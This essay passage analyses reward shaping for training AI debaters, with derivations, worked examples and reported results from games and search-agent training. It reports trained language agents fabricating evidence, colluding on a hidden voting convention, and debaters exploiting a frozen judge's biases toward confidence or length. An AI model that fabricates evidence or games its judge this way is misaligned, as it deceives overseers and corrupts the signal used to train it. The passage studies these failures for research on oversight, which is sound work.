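All of this assumes that only the potential changes. If the trainer updates the judge who also gives the verdicts, the payoffs change too, and the resulting game may have different equilibria. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen throughout training. A trainer who wants more accurate running estimates can also freeze the judge and refit only a separate predictor.

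## Placing the reward in the learning algorithm

The same per-turn rewards can reduce noise, have no effect, or change what the debaters learn, depending on the learning algorithm. In policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, correctly applied shaping does less than its name suggests.

### The judge's estimate as a baseline

After a debate, a policy-gradient method computes how to adjust the model to make each of A's speeches more likely. It multiplies each adjustment by a weight, usually the return from that speech onward. When the verdict is the only reward, the weight is $z$. With exact shaping, the weight is $z - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the judge's estimate when the speech is made.

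Write $h$ for the transcript before the speech, $a$ for a possible speech and $\pi(a \mid h)$ for its probability. Averaged over the speeches A might make, the extra term contributes

$$-p_t \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) = -p_t\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = -p_t\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible speeches add up to 1, so no adjustment can make every speech more likely at once. Subtracting the same number from every speech's weight therefore does not change the average update. In reinforcement learning, a number used this way is called a baseline. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which recovers per-step rewards from a model trained on demonstrations, gives the same derivation for undiscounted tasks and notes that this baseline doesn't require training a separate network. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove a discounted version in *Behavior Alignment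 via Reward Function Optimization*. They consider this a limitation of potential-based shaping, since a designer who adds guidance usually wants it to affect the average update.

The same holds for B, whose weight becomes $p_t - z$. Since neither debater's average update changes, shaping can't be expected to stop them from cycling between strategies or to steer them towards a different equilibrium. The Q-learning agents that Devlin and Kudenko trained on the coordination game behaved differently because their algorithm uses rewards differently. The equality is only approximate with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, because PPO limits how far one update can change a speech's probability, and the limit doesn't work the same way for positive and negative weights.

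The baseline must be the judge's estimate from before the speech. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a baseline must be independent of the sampled response once the prompt is fixed. An indexing error that subtracts the judge's post-speech estimate instead violates this condition. If the judge forecasts accurately, the weight on every speech, good or bad, then averages zero, and the debater learns nothing.

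### How much noise it removes

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that a baseline affects the variance of the updates without adding bias. This table gives the average squared weight, a rough measure of the variance, for two positions in a debate.

| A's true chance of winning | No baseline | Estimate of 0.5 | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
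| 80% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

In the first row, an estimate of 0.5 makes the weight +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, so its square is always 0.25. With the correct estimate of 0.8, the weight is +0.2 after a win (80% of debates) and −0.8 after a loss (20%), so its average square is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Gupta and colleagues warn that shaping can increase the variance, and the second row shows an example. When A's true chance of winning is $q$ and the judge's estimate is $p_t$, the average squared weight is $q(1-q) + (q - p_t)^2$. This is larger than the average without a baseline whenever $p_t$ is more than twice $q$. A judge who greatly overestimates A's chances in losing positions would therefore make A's updates noisier.

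A noisy estimate does little harm as a baseline. Suppose the judge votes eight times and each vote goes to A with probability 0.8, which is also A's true chance of winning. Sampling noise adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.02 to the average squared difference between the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the estimate, raising it from 0.16 to 0.18. A baseline therefore doesn't need the hundreds of votes required to measure a single speech's effect.

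### Comparing whole debates

Many language-model trainers already have a baseline. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. It then usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

If the trainer runs $G$ debates on one question and gives each a single score, the score for debate $i$ with exact shaping is $z_i - p_0$. The group mean is $\bar z - p_0$, and subtracting it leaves

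$$(z_i - p_0) - (\bar z - p_0) = z_i - \bar z.$$

This is the weight the debate would have had without shaping. Shaping also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so dividing by it makes no difference, and every call to the judge for a running estimate is wasted. *PhysEDA* (2026), a chip-design method in which every episode starts from an empty layout, likewise treats the starting potential as a constant that subtracting the baseline removes.

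The group mean includes the debate's own verdict, so it is not quite independent of the debate. With eight debates, $z_i - \bar z$ is seven eighths of the difference between the debate's verdict and the mean of the other seven. This makes the update slightly smaller without changing its average direction. The leave-one-out baselines covered in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) avoid this reduction.

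#### Separate groups for each role

In debate, it makes sense to form these groups by role. For each question, the trainer runs eight complete debates, subtracts A's average reward from each of A's rewards, and does the same for B. With 64 questions per update, this makes 512 debates and 128 groups. Separate groups prevent one role's built-in advantage, such as speaking last, from affecting the weights.

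Exact shaping can help here if the trainer gives each speech its own return, $z - p_t$, instead of one score for the whole debate. It still makes no difference to A's opening solution, because every debate on a question starts from the same $p_0$. But it can help with B's critiques, because they respond to different solutions, and some solutions are much easier to attack than others.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are sound and A wins 90% of debates over them, while the other four are flawed and A wins 30%. B then wins 40% overall. If the group mean is the only baseline, a critique of a sound solution gets an average weight of 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, and a critique of a flawed one gets +0.30, regardless of how good the critiques are. This adds a lot of noise but no bias, because every critique of the same solution gets the same offset. Ignoring chance variation in the group mean, the average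 squared weight is 0.24. Per-speech shaping reduces it to 0.15 if the judge's estimates after each solution are accurate.

A judge whose estimates are all too high by the same amount, say 0.1, would do just as well, because subtracting the group mean removes the error. But the judge needs to tell strong positions from weak ones. If it gives every solution the same score, the average square stays at 0.24.

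#### Branching from a shared transcript

Kenton and colleagues remove most of this noise with a branching method that keeps the earlier speeches fixed and samples several alternatives for one randomly chosen turn. Only these alternatives contribute to the update, so in the format with a solution and a critique, about half of each batch trains A and half trains B.

The alternative speeches all follow the same transcript, so $p_t$ is the same for all of them. If the algorithm subtracts their average reward, exact shaping cancels even when each speech has its own return. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and don't give its details, so it is unknown whether it subtracts the average.

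The judge could still provide an estimate from later in the debate. When the chosen turn is A's solution, its reward depends on one sampled critique and, in the longer format, one sampled rebuttal. If a solution and critique leave A with a 60% chance of winning, the verdict still varies from one rebuttal to the next, with a variance of 0.24. Replacing the verdict with the judge's estimate after the critique would remove that variance and make it unnecessary to generate the rebuttal. But the shaping would no longer be exact, because errors in the later estimate would affect which solutions A learns to write.

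### The judge as critic

Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, controls how much an algorithm relies on such later estimates. It normally uses a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. Here the judge's running estimate takes the critic's place. With no discount, a speech by A that moves the estimate from $p_{t-1}$ to $p_t$ gets the weight

$$(p_t - p_{t-1}) + \lambda\,(p_{t+1} - p_t) + \lambda^2\,(p_{t+2} - p_{t+1}) + \cdots,$$

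where the last change is the verdict minus the last estimate. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the changes add up to $z - p_{t-1}$, the weight from exact shaping. At 0, only the immediate change counts. Schulman and colleagues describe λ as an extra discount applied after reward shaping.

Alice's passport objection raised the judge's estimate from 0.30 to 0.80, Bob's reply lowered it to 0.15, and Alice lost. The objection's weight is therefore $0.50 - 0.65\lambda - 0.15\lambda^2$, which is zero when λ is 2/3. Training on this debate makes the objection more likely if λ is below 2/3 and less likely if λ is above it.

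Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate however bad the critic is. Any smaller value introduces bias if the critic is inaccurate. An error in $p_{t-1}$ never causes bias, because $p_{t-1}$ is the same for every speech A could make at that point. The bias comes from errors in later estimates that depend on what A said.

Suppose the judge overrates A by 0.10 whenever A sounds confident, and the error lasts for $k$ estimates. The weight gains 0.10 when the error begins and loses $0.10\,\lambda^k$ when it ends, which leaves a bonus of $0.10\,(1 - \lambda^k)$.

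| λ | Error corrected at the next estimate | Error lasting three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

At λ = 0, A would do well to sound confident even if it lowered the chance of winning by 9 percentage points.

Applying λ after every speech also brings back a milder form of own-turn credit. The bold claim raised the estimate from 0.50 to 0.90 before B's refutation lowered it to 0.45, so its weight is $0.40 - 0.45\lambda$. The modest claim led to 0.60 and then 0.55, so its weight is $0.10 - 0.05\lambda$. The bold claim has the higher weight whenever λ is below 0.75, even though it leaves A worse off. Measuring each change from one of A's turns to its next, as in whole-path credit, prevents this at any λ.

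Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ in their robot-locomotion experiments was well below the best discount factor. They suggest this is because λ introduces far less bias than discounting when the critic is reasonably accurate. That argument is weaker for debate when the judge is frozen. Their critic learned from the returns the robot actually got, so training could correct its errors, whereas a frozen judge makes the same errors throughout training and the debaters have an incentive to find them. A low λ also has less noise to remove in a debate, because only a few speeches follow any given one.

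A trainer can combine the judge with a learned critic. *VETTA* (2026) trains language models on multi-turn tasks using a lightweight critic with separate outputs for the value of each turn and each token. In debate, a turn-level critic trained on shaped rewards would learn to predict $z - p_t$, the judge's average error in each position, which would be zero if the judge were always right. Adding $p_t$ back to the critic's prediction gives a corrected estimate of A's chance of winning.

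Once the critic is fully trained, shaping has no effect on the weights, because it leaves every advantage unchanged, as Schulman and colleagues show. Shaping helps earlier in training, when the critic is still inaccurate and the judge's estimate gives it a better starting point.

### Shaping as a starting value

Value-based methods such as Q-learning mostly choose the action with the highest estimated value instead of adjusting a policy directly. In these methods, shaping changes where learning starts.

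Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that gets shaping rewards with one that gets none but whose initial value for every action in a state is higher by that state's potential. He proved that if both have the same experiences, their values change by the same amounts at every step.

For example, suppose the judge's estimate is 0.30 when A speaks and 0.45 when A's next turn comes. A shaped learner whose values all start at 0 receives a reward of 0.15 and raises the value of A's speech by a fraction of 0.15. An unshaped learner starts with a value of 0.30 for every speech in the earlier position and 0.45 for every speech in the later one. The speech led to a position worth 0.15 more than the speech's starting value, so this learner raises that value by the same fraction of 0.15.

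The two learners will also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between the values in a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all policies in use meet this condition. He concludes that when the states can be listed in a table, designers should set the initial values instead of changing the algorithm.

Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose initial values are too low may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task before it first reaches its goal. With high initial values and no randomness, the number grows only polynomially. A judge who underrates a promising line of argument could likewise keep a value-based debater from trying it for a long time.

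A win probability at least has the right scale for a potential. Müller and Kudenko derive bounds on the potential for tasks in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. Without discounting, it should lie between the rewards for failure and success, so that success always looks better than expected and failure worse. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition.

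Wiewiora's equivalence assumes a fixed potential, and Müller and Kudenko point out that it fails when the potential changes during training. The equivalence also applies less directly to language models, which can't store a value for every possible speech. But Wiewiora extends the result to other methods that learn values from successive estimates, which is why shaping gives a learned critic a better starting point.

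### Standardizing each turn separately

Trainers often standardize rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Standardizing the rewards separately for each turn of a debate breaks the cancellation that exact shaping depends on.

*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions by searching, and rewards each search for the change in the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It deliberately compares each change only with changes on the same turn of other attempts at the same question. Attempts have more similar contexts at the same turn (average similarity 0.62) than at different turns (0.38). A very useful first search also leaves less for later ones to add, so comparing all turns together could make good later searches look poor.

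In a debate, suppose A's opening typically moves the estimate a little, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rest of the debate moves it by 0.30. Let $z$ be A's share of the judge's final votes. Apart from constants, A's standardized total is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{0.05} + \frac{z - p_1}{0.30} = 20\,(p_1 - p_0) + 3.3\,(z - p_1).$$

A gain on the opening counts six times as much as an equal gain later. If A raises the estimate by 0.06 in its opening and then loses all of that gain, its total is 1.2 − 0.2 = +1.0, when it should be 0. The estimate after the opening no longer cancels out of the sum, so A breaks even if it gives up five points of its final vote share for every point it adds to that estimate. Training would therefore favor openings that raise the judge's estimate, even if the gain doesn't last.

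*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* standardizes the rewards from all the turns for a question together, so larger rewards keep their relative size. This preserves the cancellation if every debate has the same number of turns. When lengths vary, subtracting the common mean from each turn's reward gives A a bonus or a penalty for every extra turn. If the average reward per turn is negative, longer debates score higher.

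Debate length also matters when the trainer standardizes only the verdict but averages over turns instead of debates. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) calculates the effect for win-or-lose rewards. If lost debates have twice as many turns as won ones, averaging over turns instead of debates increases the weight on each winning turn by 41% and reduces the weight on each losing turn by 29%.

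Standardizing can also undo the precaution of scaling down the shaping reward. A trainer who isn't sure about that reward might multiply it by 0.01 to keep any mistake small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows why this can fail when every attempt in a group fails its task. Suppose A loses all eight debates and the trainer has forgotten to set the terminal potential to zero. A's scores then differ only by a hundredth of the differences among the judge's final estimates. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.01 and makes these differences as large as those between wins and losses in another group. Even when the terminal potential is zero and the totals agree, standardizing individual turn rewards has a similar effect, because the rewards still vary from turn to turn.

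In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap between the theorem and the algorithm. They train a model that can write code to crop or zoom into an image before answering a question. The model answers once before using the tool and again afterwards, and they reward the change in correctness. This reward is a difference of potentials, and they cite the 1999 theorem to support it. But they apply the reward to whole attempts and standardize it within each group, so they call the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee." They also don't claim that the reward reduces variance, since the difference between two scores can be noisier than either score.

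Two other features of *TACO* would cause problems in a debate. First, it switches off the reward for the change when the tool made the answer worse, because a separate reward for the final answer already handles those cases. A debater could therefore gain reward by conceding points and winning them back. Second, it doesn't subtract the last score at the end, so the judge's final estimate would stay in the total.

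A trainer who wants to keep the guarantee can calculate each speech's full shaped return, subtract the mean for that role and turn, and then divide by a single number for the whole group. The division changes how much each question counts in training but not which speeches are favored.

### Choices and surviving guarantees

The table assumes no discount, a terminal potential of zero and whole-path credit, except where a row changes one of these.

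| Choice | Effect on learning | What survives if the judge's estimates are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with per-speech weight $z - p_t$ | Average update unchanged, variance higher or lower | The equilibria and the average update |
| One score per debate, minus the role's group mean | None | Everything, since $p_0$ cancels |
| Per-speech returns, minus the role's group mean | Less noise if the judge can tell strong positions from weak ones | The equilibria and the average direction of the update |
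| Alternatives branched from one transcript, minus their mean | None | Everything, since $p_t$ cancels |
| λ below 1 with the judge as critic | Less noise and more credit for immediate changes | No general guarantee |
| Exact shaping with a learned critic | Critic starts from the judge's estimate | The equilibria, and the average update if λ is 1 |
| Exact shaping in Q-learning | Same as adding $p_t$ to the initial values | The equilibria, but not learning speed or which equilibrium the debaters find |
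| Each turn standardized separately | Turns with small typical changes count for more | No general guarantee |

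## What comparable rewards have achieved in training

The closest test of exact shaping in a two-player zero-sum game comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each player starts with one base on a grid, builds an army by taking land, and wins by capturing the other player's base. Players see only the squares near their land. A game lasts hundreds of moves, and the only built-in reward is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser at the end.

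### A head start in a long game

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play with PPO. Their potential compares the two players' land, troops and castles (squares that produce extra troops). It is positive for the player who is ahead, and the other player's potential is its negative, just as B's potential in a debate would be $-p_t$ if A's were $p_t$.

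The agent trained without shaping soon put nearly all its effort into gathering troops and attacking, a strategy that experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent took fewer risks and built up a lead in land and troops, and it won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent.

That figure probably overstates the improvement. Against a third opponent, trained only by imitation, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one 68.8%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. The comparison also used only one agent of each kind, so part of the difference could come from a lucky training run.

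Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained four agents on the win-or-lose reward alone and four on the same reward plus the change in this potential:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right).$$

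Here $a$ and $l$ are the player's troops and land, $a'$ and $l'$ are the opponent's, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. A player with at least 30% more land than the opponent therefore gets the full 0.3 for land. The discount was 1 and the terminal potential was zero, so this shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged.

Each shaped agent had an unshaped counterpart that started from the same random seed. The table gives the shaped agents' lead in Elo rating points, where a 150-point lead corresponds to winning about 70% of games.

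| Training so far | Average lead of the shaped agents | The four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,500 iterations | Behind | |
| 5,000 iterations (24 hours) | 149 | Shaped agent ahead in all four |
| 10,000 iterations (48 hours) | 93 | +219, +152, +2 and −1 |

The early deficit may come from the training schedule. All eight agents began on boards where the two bases were only 2 to 6 squares apart, and land matters little when a quick attack can end the game. Once the bases were further apart, the potential became a better guide. By the end, two of the four unshaped agents had caught up with their partners. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training, but they didn't continue the comparison long enough to test this.

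They trained their final agent on the win-or-lose reward alone, for seven days on four GPUs. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site and beat one of the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67. It also beat the shaped agent from 2025 by 22 games to 1, losing only when its connection failed. This last result is little evidence about shaping, because the new agent also had a different network and much more training. But the agent's record does show that self-play can reach superhuman level without per-turn rewards, even when games last about 730 turns. The agent did need the easier starting positions, because an agent that starts out playing at random almost never captures a distant base.

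Debates are much shorter, so shaping may help less. Straka and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which gives a change 20 moves later a weight of only 0.12. The final result can therefore affect most moves only through the critic, whose estimates are uninformative early in training. Shaping gives the learner immediate feedback on changes in the potential. In a four-speech debate, by contrast, the same λ gives the verdict a weight of 0.66 even for the opening speech.

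### Paying speakers for changing listeners' beliefs

Sarkar and colleagues trained language models to talk in a text version of the game Among Us, where, unlike in Generals.io, players speak to each other. Four crewmates try to complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, everyone alive discusses who the impostor is and then votes to eject someone. The crewmates get a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus some reward for completing tasks.

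Before the discussion and after every message, the program asked each living crewmate whom it would vote for and recorded the probability it gave to the true impostor. With $C_t$ for the set of living crewmates and $b_t^k$ for crewmate $k$'s probability, the reward for the crewmate who had just spoken was

$$B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} b_t^k,$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates gave the true impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it, the speaker earned 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Impostors received the same quantity with its sign reversed, so they gained by misleading the others.

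The crewmates also had to learn to listen. Sarkar and colleagues trained them directly to predict the true impostor after each message, because a belief that responds to messages at random would make a useless reward. They compared several versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| No training on the game | Won less than 20% of games |
| Game rewards only | Won far more, but voted almost at random |
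| Game rewards and listening | Another large gain |
| Game rewards, listening and the speaking reward | Best, about twice the win rate of game rewards only |

The doubling comes mostly from learning to listen. Sarkar and colleagues describe the further gain from the speaking reward as relatively small, and note that models trained without it already shared their suspicions. Even that small gain is hard to attribute to the speaking reward alone, because the two versions also differ in how strongly they learned to listen. For stability, Sarkar and colleagues gave the listening objective a weight of 3.0 in the full version and 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward.

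The reward also breaks both conditions for leaving the game unchanged. It uses own-turn credit, so a crewmate loses nothing when the impostor's next message reverses the change in beliefs. It also doesn't subtract the final beliefs, so crewmates earn extra for ending a discussion with accurate beliefs even if they go on to lose. With three crewmates alive, raising the probability each one assigns to the true impostor from 0.2 to 0.9 earns 2.1 in total, slightly more than the difference between winning and losing.

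The trained crewmates often made up evidence, saying whatever was most likely to persuade the others to eject the right player. The speaking reward doesn't discourage this, because false evidence against the true impostor is rewarded as much as real evidence. In other runs, the crewmates agreed on a convention of staying silent and voting against whoever spoke, which was only ever the impostor. This won nearly every game against an impostor that hadn't yet adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy frozen, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention. A frozen debate judge should provide similar protection, since it can't learn a convention along with the debaters.

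The impostors learned too, mainly by copying how the crewmates talked and by accusing someone else. After several rounds of the two sides training against each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The learned discussions therefore remained effective against an adversary, although this test doesn't separate the effect of the speaking reward from that of the rest of the training.

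### Search agents and a known answer

Per-turn rewards based on changing beliefs are most common in training models to answer questions by searching. There is no opponent, and the trainer knows the correct answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called IGPO that rewards each search for making the correct answer $a$ more likely:

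$$r_t = \log \pi(a \mid h_t) - \log \pi(a \mid h_{t-1}).$$

Here $h_t$ is the transcript after turn $t$ and π is the model in training. The formula averages the logarithm over the answer's words and word fragments so long answers don't count for more. For a one-word answer, raising its probability from 1% to 2% earns as much reward as raising it from 50% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues wanted to help with questions on which every attempt fails. GRPO provides no training signal on these questions because every attempt gets the same reward, but changes in the answer's probability still differ between attempts. Measuring these changes also takes little compute. The researchers append one copy of the answer for each turn and restrict each copy to the text up to its own turn, so a single pass through the model scores every turn. A debate trainer who reads the judge's estimate from token probabilities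 could do the same with copies of the question "Who will win?"

#### With and without the turn reward

A²TGPO uses the change in the probability instead of the change in its logarithm. Chen and colleagues tested their method on three models against IGPO and against GRPO, which has no turn reward. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. Multi-hop questions require combining facts from several documents.

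| Model and questions | GRPO | IGPO | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | 46.02 | 44.88 | 48.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-hop | 46.76 | 47.07 | 48.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop | 43.19 | 43.43 | 45.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, single-hop | 54.97 | 55.12 | 56.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, single-hop | 55.00 | 55.27 | 57.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-hop | 53.96 | 54.24 | 56.25 |

IGPO's turn reward made almost no difference in five of the six rows and lowered the score in the other. These results may understate how well IGPO works. Chen and colleagues describe it as standardizing the turn rewards and the final reward together, but Wang and colleagues standardize them separately. If the test used the joint version, it didn't quite test the published method.

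A²TGPO beat GRPO by 1.5 to 2.6 points. It uses the same kind of signal as IGPO, so most of its advantage must come from how it processes that signal. On multi-hop questions with Qwen3-4B, standardizing each turn separately added 1.39 points to IGPO's score. Rescaling the summed rewards according to the number of turns left added 0.44 points. Letting the policy change more on turns with large gains and less on the others added 1.35 points.

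A better learning algorithm can produce gains of a similar size without turn rewards. With Qwen3-4B, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples more attempts and limits updates differently, scored 46.65 on multi-hop questions and 56.33 on single-hop ones. Its single-hop score was only 0.11 below A²TGPO's, but DAPO generated about three times as many attempts per step.

These searches are about as long as a debate, averaging 3.45 tool calls per attempt on multi-hop questions and 2.05 on single-hop ones. A gain of a couple of points may therefore be a more realistic expectation for debate than the large early lead in Generals.io.

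#### A collapse that turn rewards prevented

The most dramatic result comes from *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by choosing which documents to read. The reward for each reading turn is again the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, but here a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability. The answer earns an F1 score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the correct answer, or −2 if the output breaks the required format.

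| Training steps | F1 with GRPO | F1 with CIGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 50 | 0.430 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.432 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.518 |

GRPO and CIGPO performed equally well after 50 steps. Then the GRPO model broke the format more and more often, until every attempt earned −2. Because all the rewards were equal, the updates stopped and the model couldn't recover. CIGPO's turn rewards still varied somewhat between attempts, so its training continued.

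Dou ran each method only once and compared two attempts per question, so a tie left no learning signal for that question. Larger groups of attempts might have avoided the collapse even without turn rewards. Dou also suggests that any signal might have worked if it varied between attempts, whether or not it measured progress towards the answer. Late in training, the share of CIGPO's answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24.2% to 15.0% even as F1 rose, so the improvement depends on the measure.

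Debate training can produce similar ties. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, for example, the critic won almost every question. Exact shaping can't help a debater that always loses, because its average update is zero with or without the shaping. CIGPO could help because its turn rewards change what the model is trained to maximize. A trainer who wants to keep the original game needs another way to break the ties, such as easier opponents, much as the Generals.io agents started with nearby bases.

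#### Why breaking the conditions did little harm

None of the three search methods meets the conditions for policy invariance. They leave the final estimate in the total reward, and they standardize rewards in ways that can stop the other estimates from cancelling. Chen and colleagues also divide the summed rewards by the square root of the number of turns left, which would prevent cancellation even without standardization. Dou credits each turn only for its own change in the estimate and raises the weight of the turn rewards from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. The rising weight alone would not break policy invariance, because scaling a potential gives another potential.

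The leftover estimate matters less here than in debate because the trainer knows the correct answer. A model that assigns that answer a high probability at the end of its search will usually give it, so the bonus and the original reward mostly favor the same behavior. In debate, the same bonus would also reward a false argument that the opponent failed to rebut.

### Facts, known answers and opinions

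In Generals.io, both players try to change the potential, but they can do so only by gaining or losing land and troops, not by how they describe the position. The potential can still be misleading, since a player with less land may be about to capture the enemy base.

The search rewards depend on a model's judgment, but the searcher isn't told which answer the trainer is tracking, so it can't simply argue for that answer. It might guess correctly and commit too early, but a wrong guess would usually lower the score. Finding relevant evidence is its most reliable way to earn the reward.

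A debater always knows which way it wants the judge's estimate to move. The crewmates in Among Us were in a similar position once they had decided whom to accuse, and invented evidence then became useful to them. Their reward depended on who the impostor really was, whereas a debater earns just as much for moving the judge toward the wrong answer. The opponent's replies are the main check on how a debater moves the judge.

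Exact shaping preserves the game whatever potential is used, but how much it speeds up training depends on how well the potential predicts the winner. Land and troop counts predicted the winner well enough to give the shaped agents a clear lead after a day of training. A judge's estimate could do better or worse, depending on how often the side it favors mid-debate goes on to win.

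## When the judge's estimate is miscalibrated

Suppose a trainer mistakenly stores the judge's probability for B wherever the code expects the probability for A. Take the earlier debate in which the estimate for A went from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65 before A won. The stored numbers are 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.35. A's rewards become −0.20 for a good solution, +0.30 for a damaging critique, −0.25 for a good rebuttal and +0.65 at the verdict. Every reward before the verdict has the wrong sign, yet the total is 0.50, the same as with correct estimates. Exact shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged for any potential, including this one and the random numbers that Devlin and Kudenko used in their maze.

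A wrong estimate can still slow training. If A really wins 20% of the time from some position, the reversed estimate is 0.8. A's average squared weight is then 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, compared with 0.20 with no estimate. The learner therefore needs roughly two and a half times as many debates to average out the noise. A run with a fixed budget may stop well short of the equilibrium that the theorem shows is preserved.

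Errors do more damage when the algorithm relies on intermediate estimates. With λ below 1, later changes in the estimate no longer fully cancel earlier ones, so part of an error can stay in a speech's weight. If the changes replace the verdict as the whole reward, the debaters are in effect rewarded according to the last estimate, so with the reversed numbers both would learn to lose.

### Four errors in one debate

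Write $q_t$ for A's true chance of winning after speech $t$, given how both sides argue, and $e_t$ for the judge's error, so that $p_t = q_t + e_t$. The reward for a turn is then

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = (q_t - q_{t-1}) + (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

Only changes in the judge's error affect the per-turn rewards, so a large constant error can do less harm than a small one that varies. The table shows four errors applied to the same debate, where we assume A's true chances of winning are 0.50, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65.

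| Judge's error | A's solution | B's critique | A's rebuttal | Verdict: A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Always 0.10 too high | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Halfway between the truth and 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.125 | +0.425 |
| 0.05 too favorable to the last speaker | +0.25 | −0.40 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 too high after a long solution, until the critique | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.35 |

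A constant offset in the judge's estimates cancels out of the reward for every speech and affects only the reward at the verdict. If all debates have the same number of speeches, the offset shifts the weight of everything A could say at a given point by the same amount, so it doesn't favor any one choice over another. If lengths vary and λ is below 1, an offset in A's favor lets A gain slightly by prolonging the debate, because the deduction at the verdict counts for less the later it comes.

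Squeezing is also fairly harmless. Suppose the judge reports $0.5 + s(q_t - 0.5)$, with $s = 0.5$ in the table, and the verdict comes $k$ changes after the speech. The part of the average weight that depends on the speech is

$$\big[s + (1 - s)\lambda^k\big]\, q_t.$$

The bracket is positive at every λ, so the better speech still gets the higher weight. This also holds if the judge exaggerates ($s$ above 1), which may be the more common problem with AI judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes them as poorly calibrated and overconfident. But if the changes in the estimate replace the verdict as the reward, halving them doubles the relative weight of any length penalty. Real judges also won't distort every estimate by the same factor, and uneven distortion can change which of two risky strategies scores higher.

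If the judge's estimate swings towards whoever spoke last, A gets the same bonus whatever it says on a given turn, so this bias also works like a baseline. The bias cancels almost entirely if the trainer measures the change in the estimate from just before one of A's turns to just before the next, because the judge has just read B both times. It distorts incentives when a debater can add speeches or arrange to speak last.

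The direction of the swing varies between judges. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge debates from a website, which they chose so that speaking last gave no real advantage. GPT-3.5 named the last speaker as the winner 64% of the time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) likewise found that an AI judge favored the second debater.

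People favored the first speaker instead in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), where 369 participants each read one debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they picked the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference in accuracy may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

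### A liking for length or confidence

A bias toward length or confidence is more harmful because the error depends on what the debater chooses to write. In the last row of the table, B's critique removes the extra 0.10 that A's long solution earned, but A keeps part of it whenever λ is below 1.

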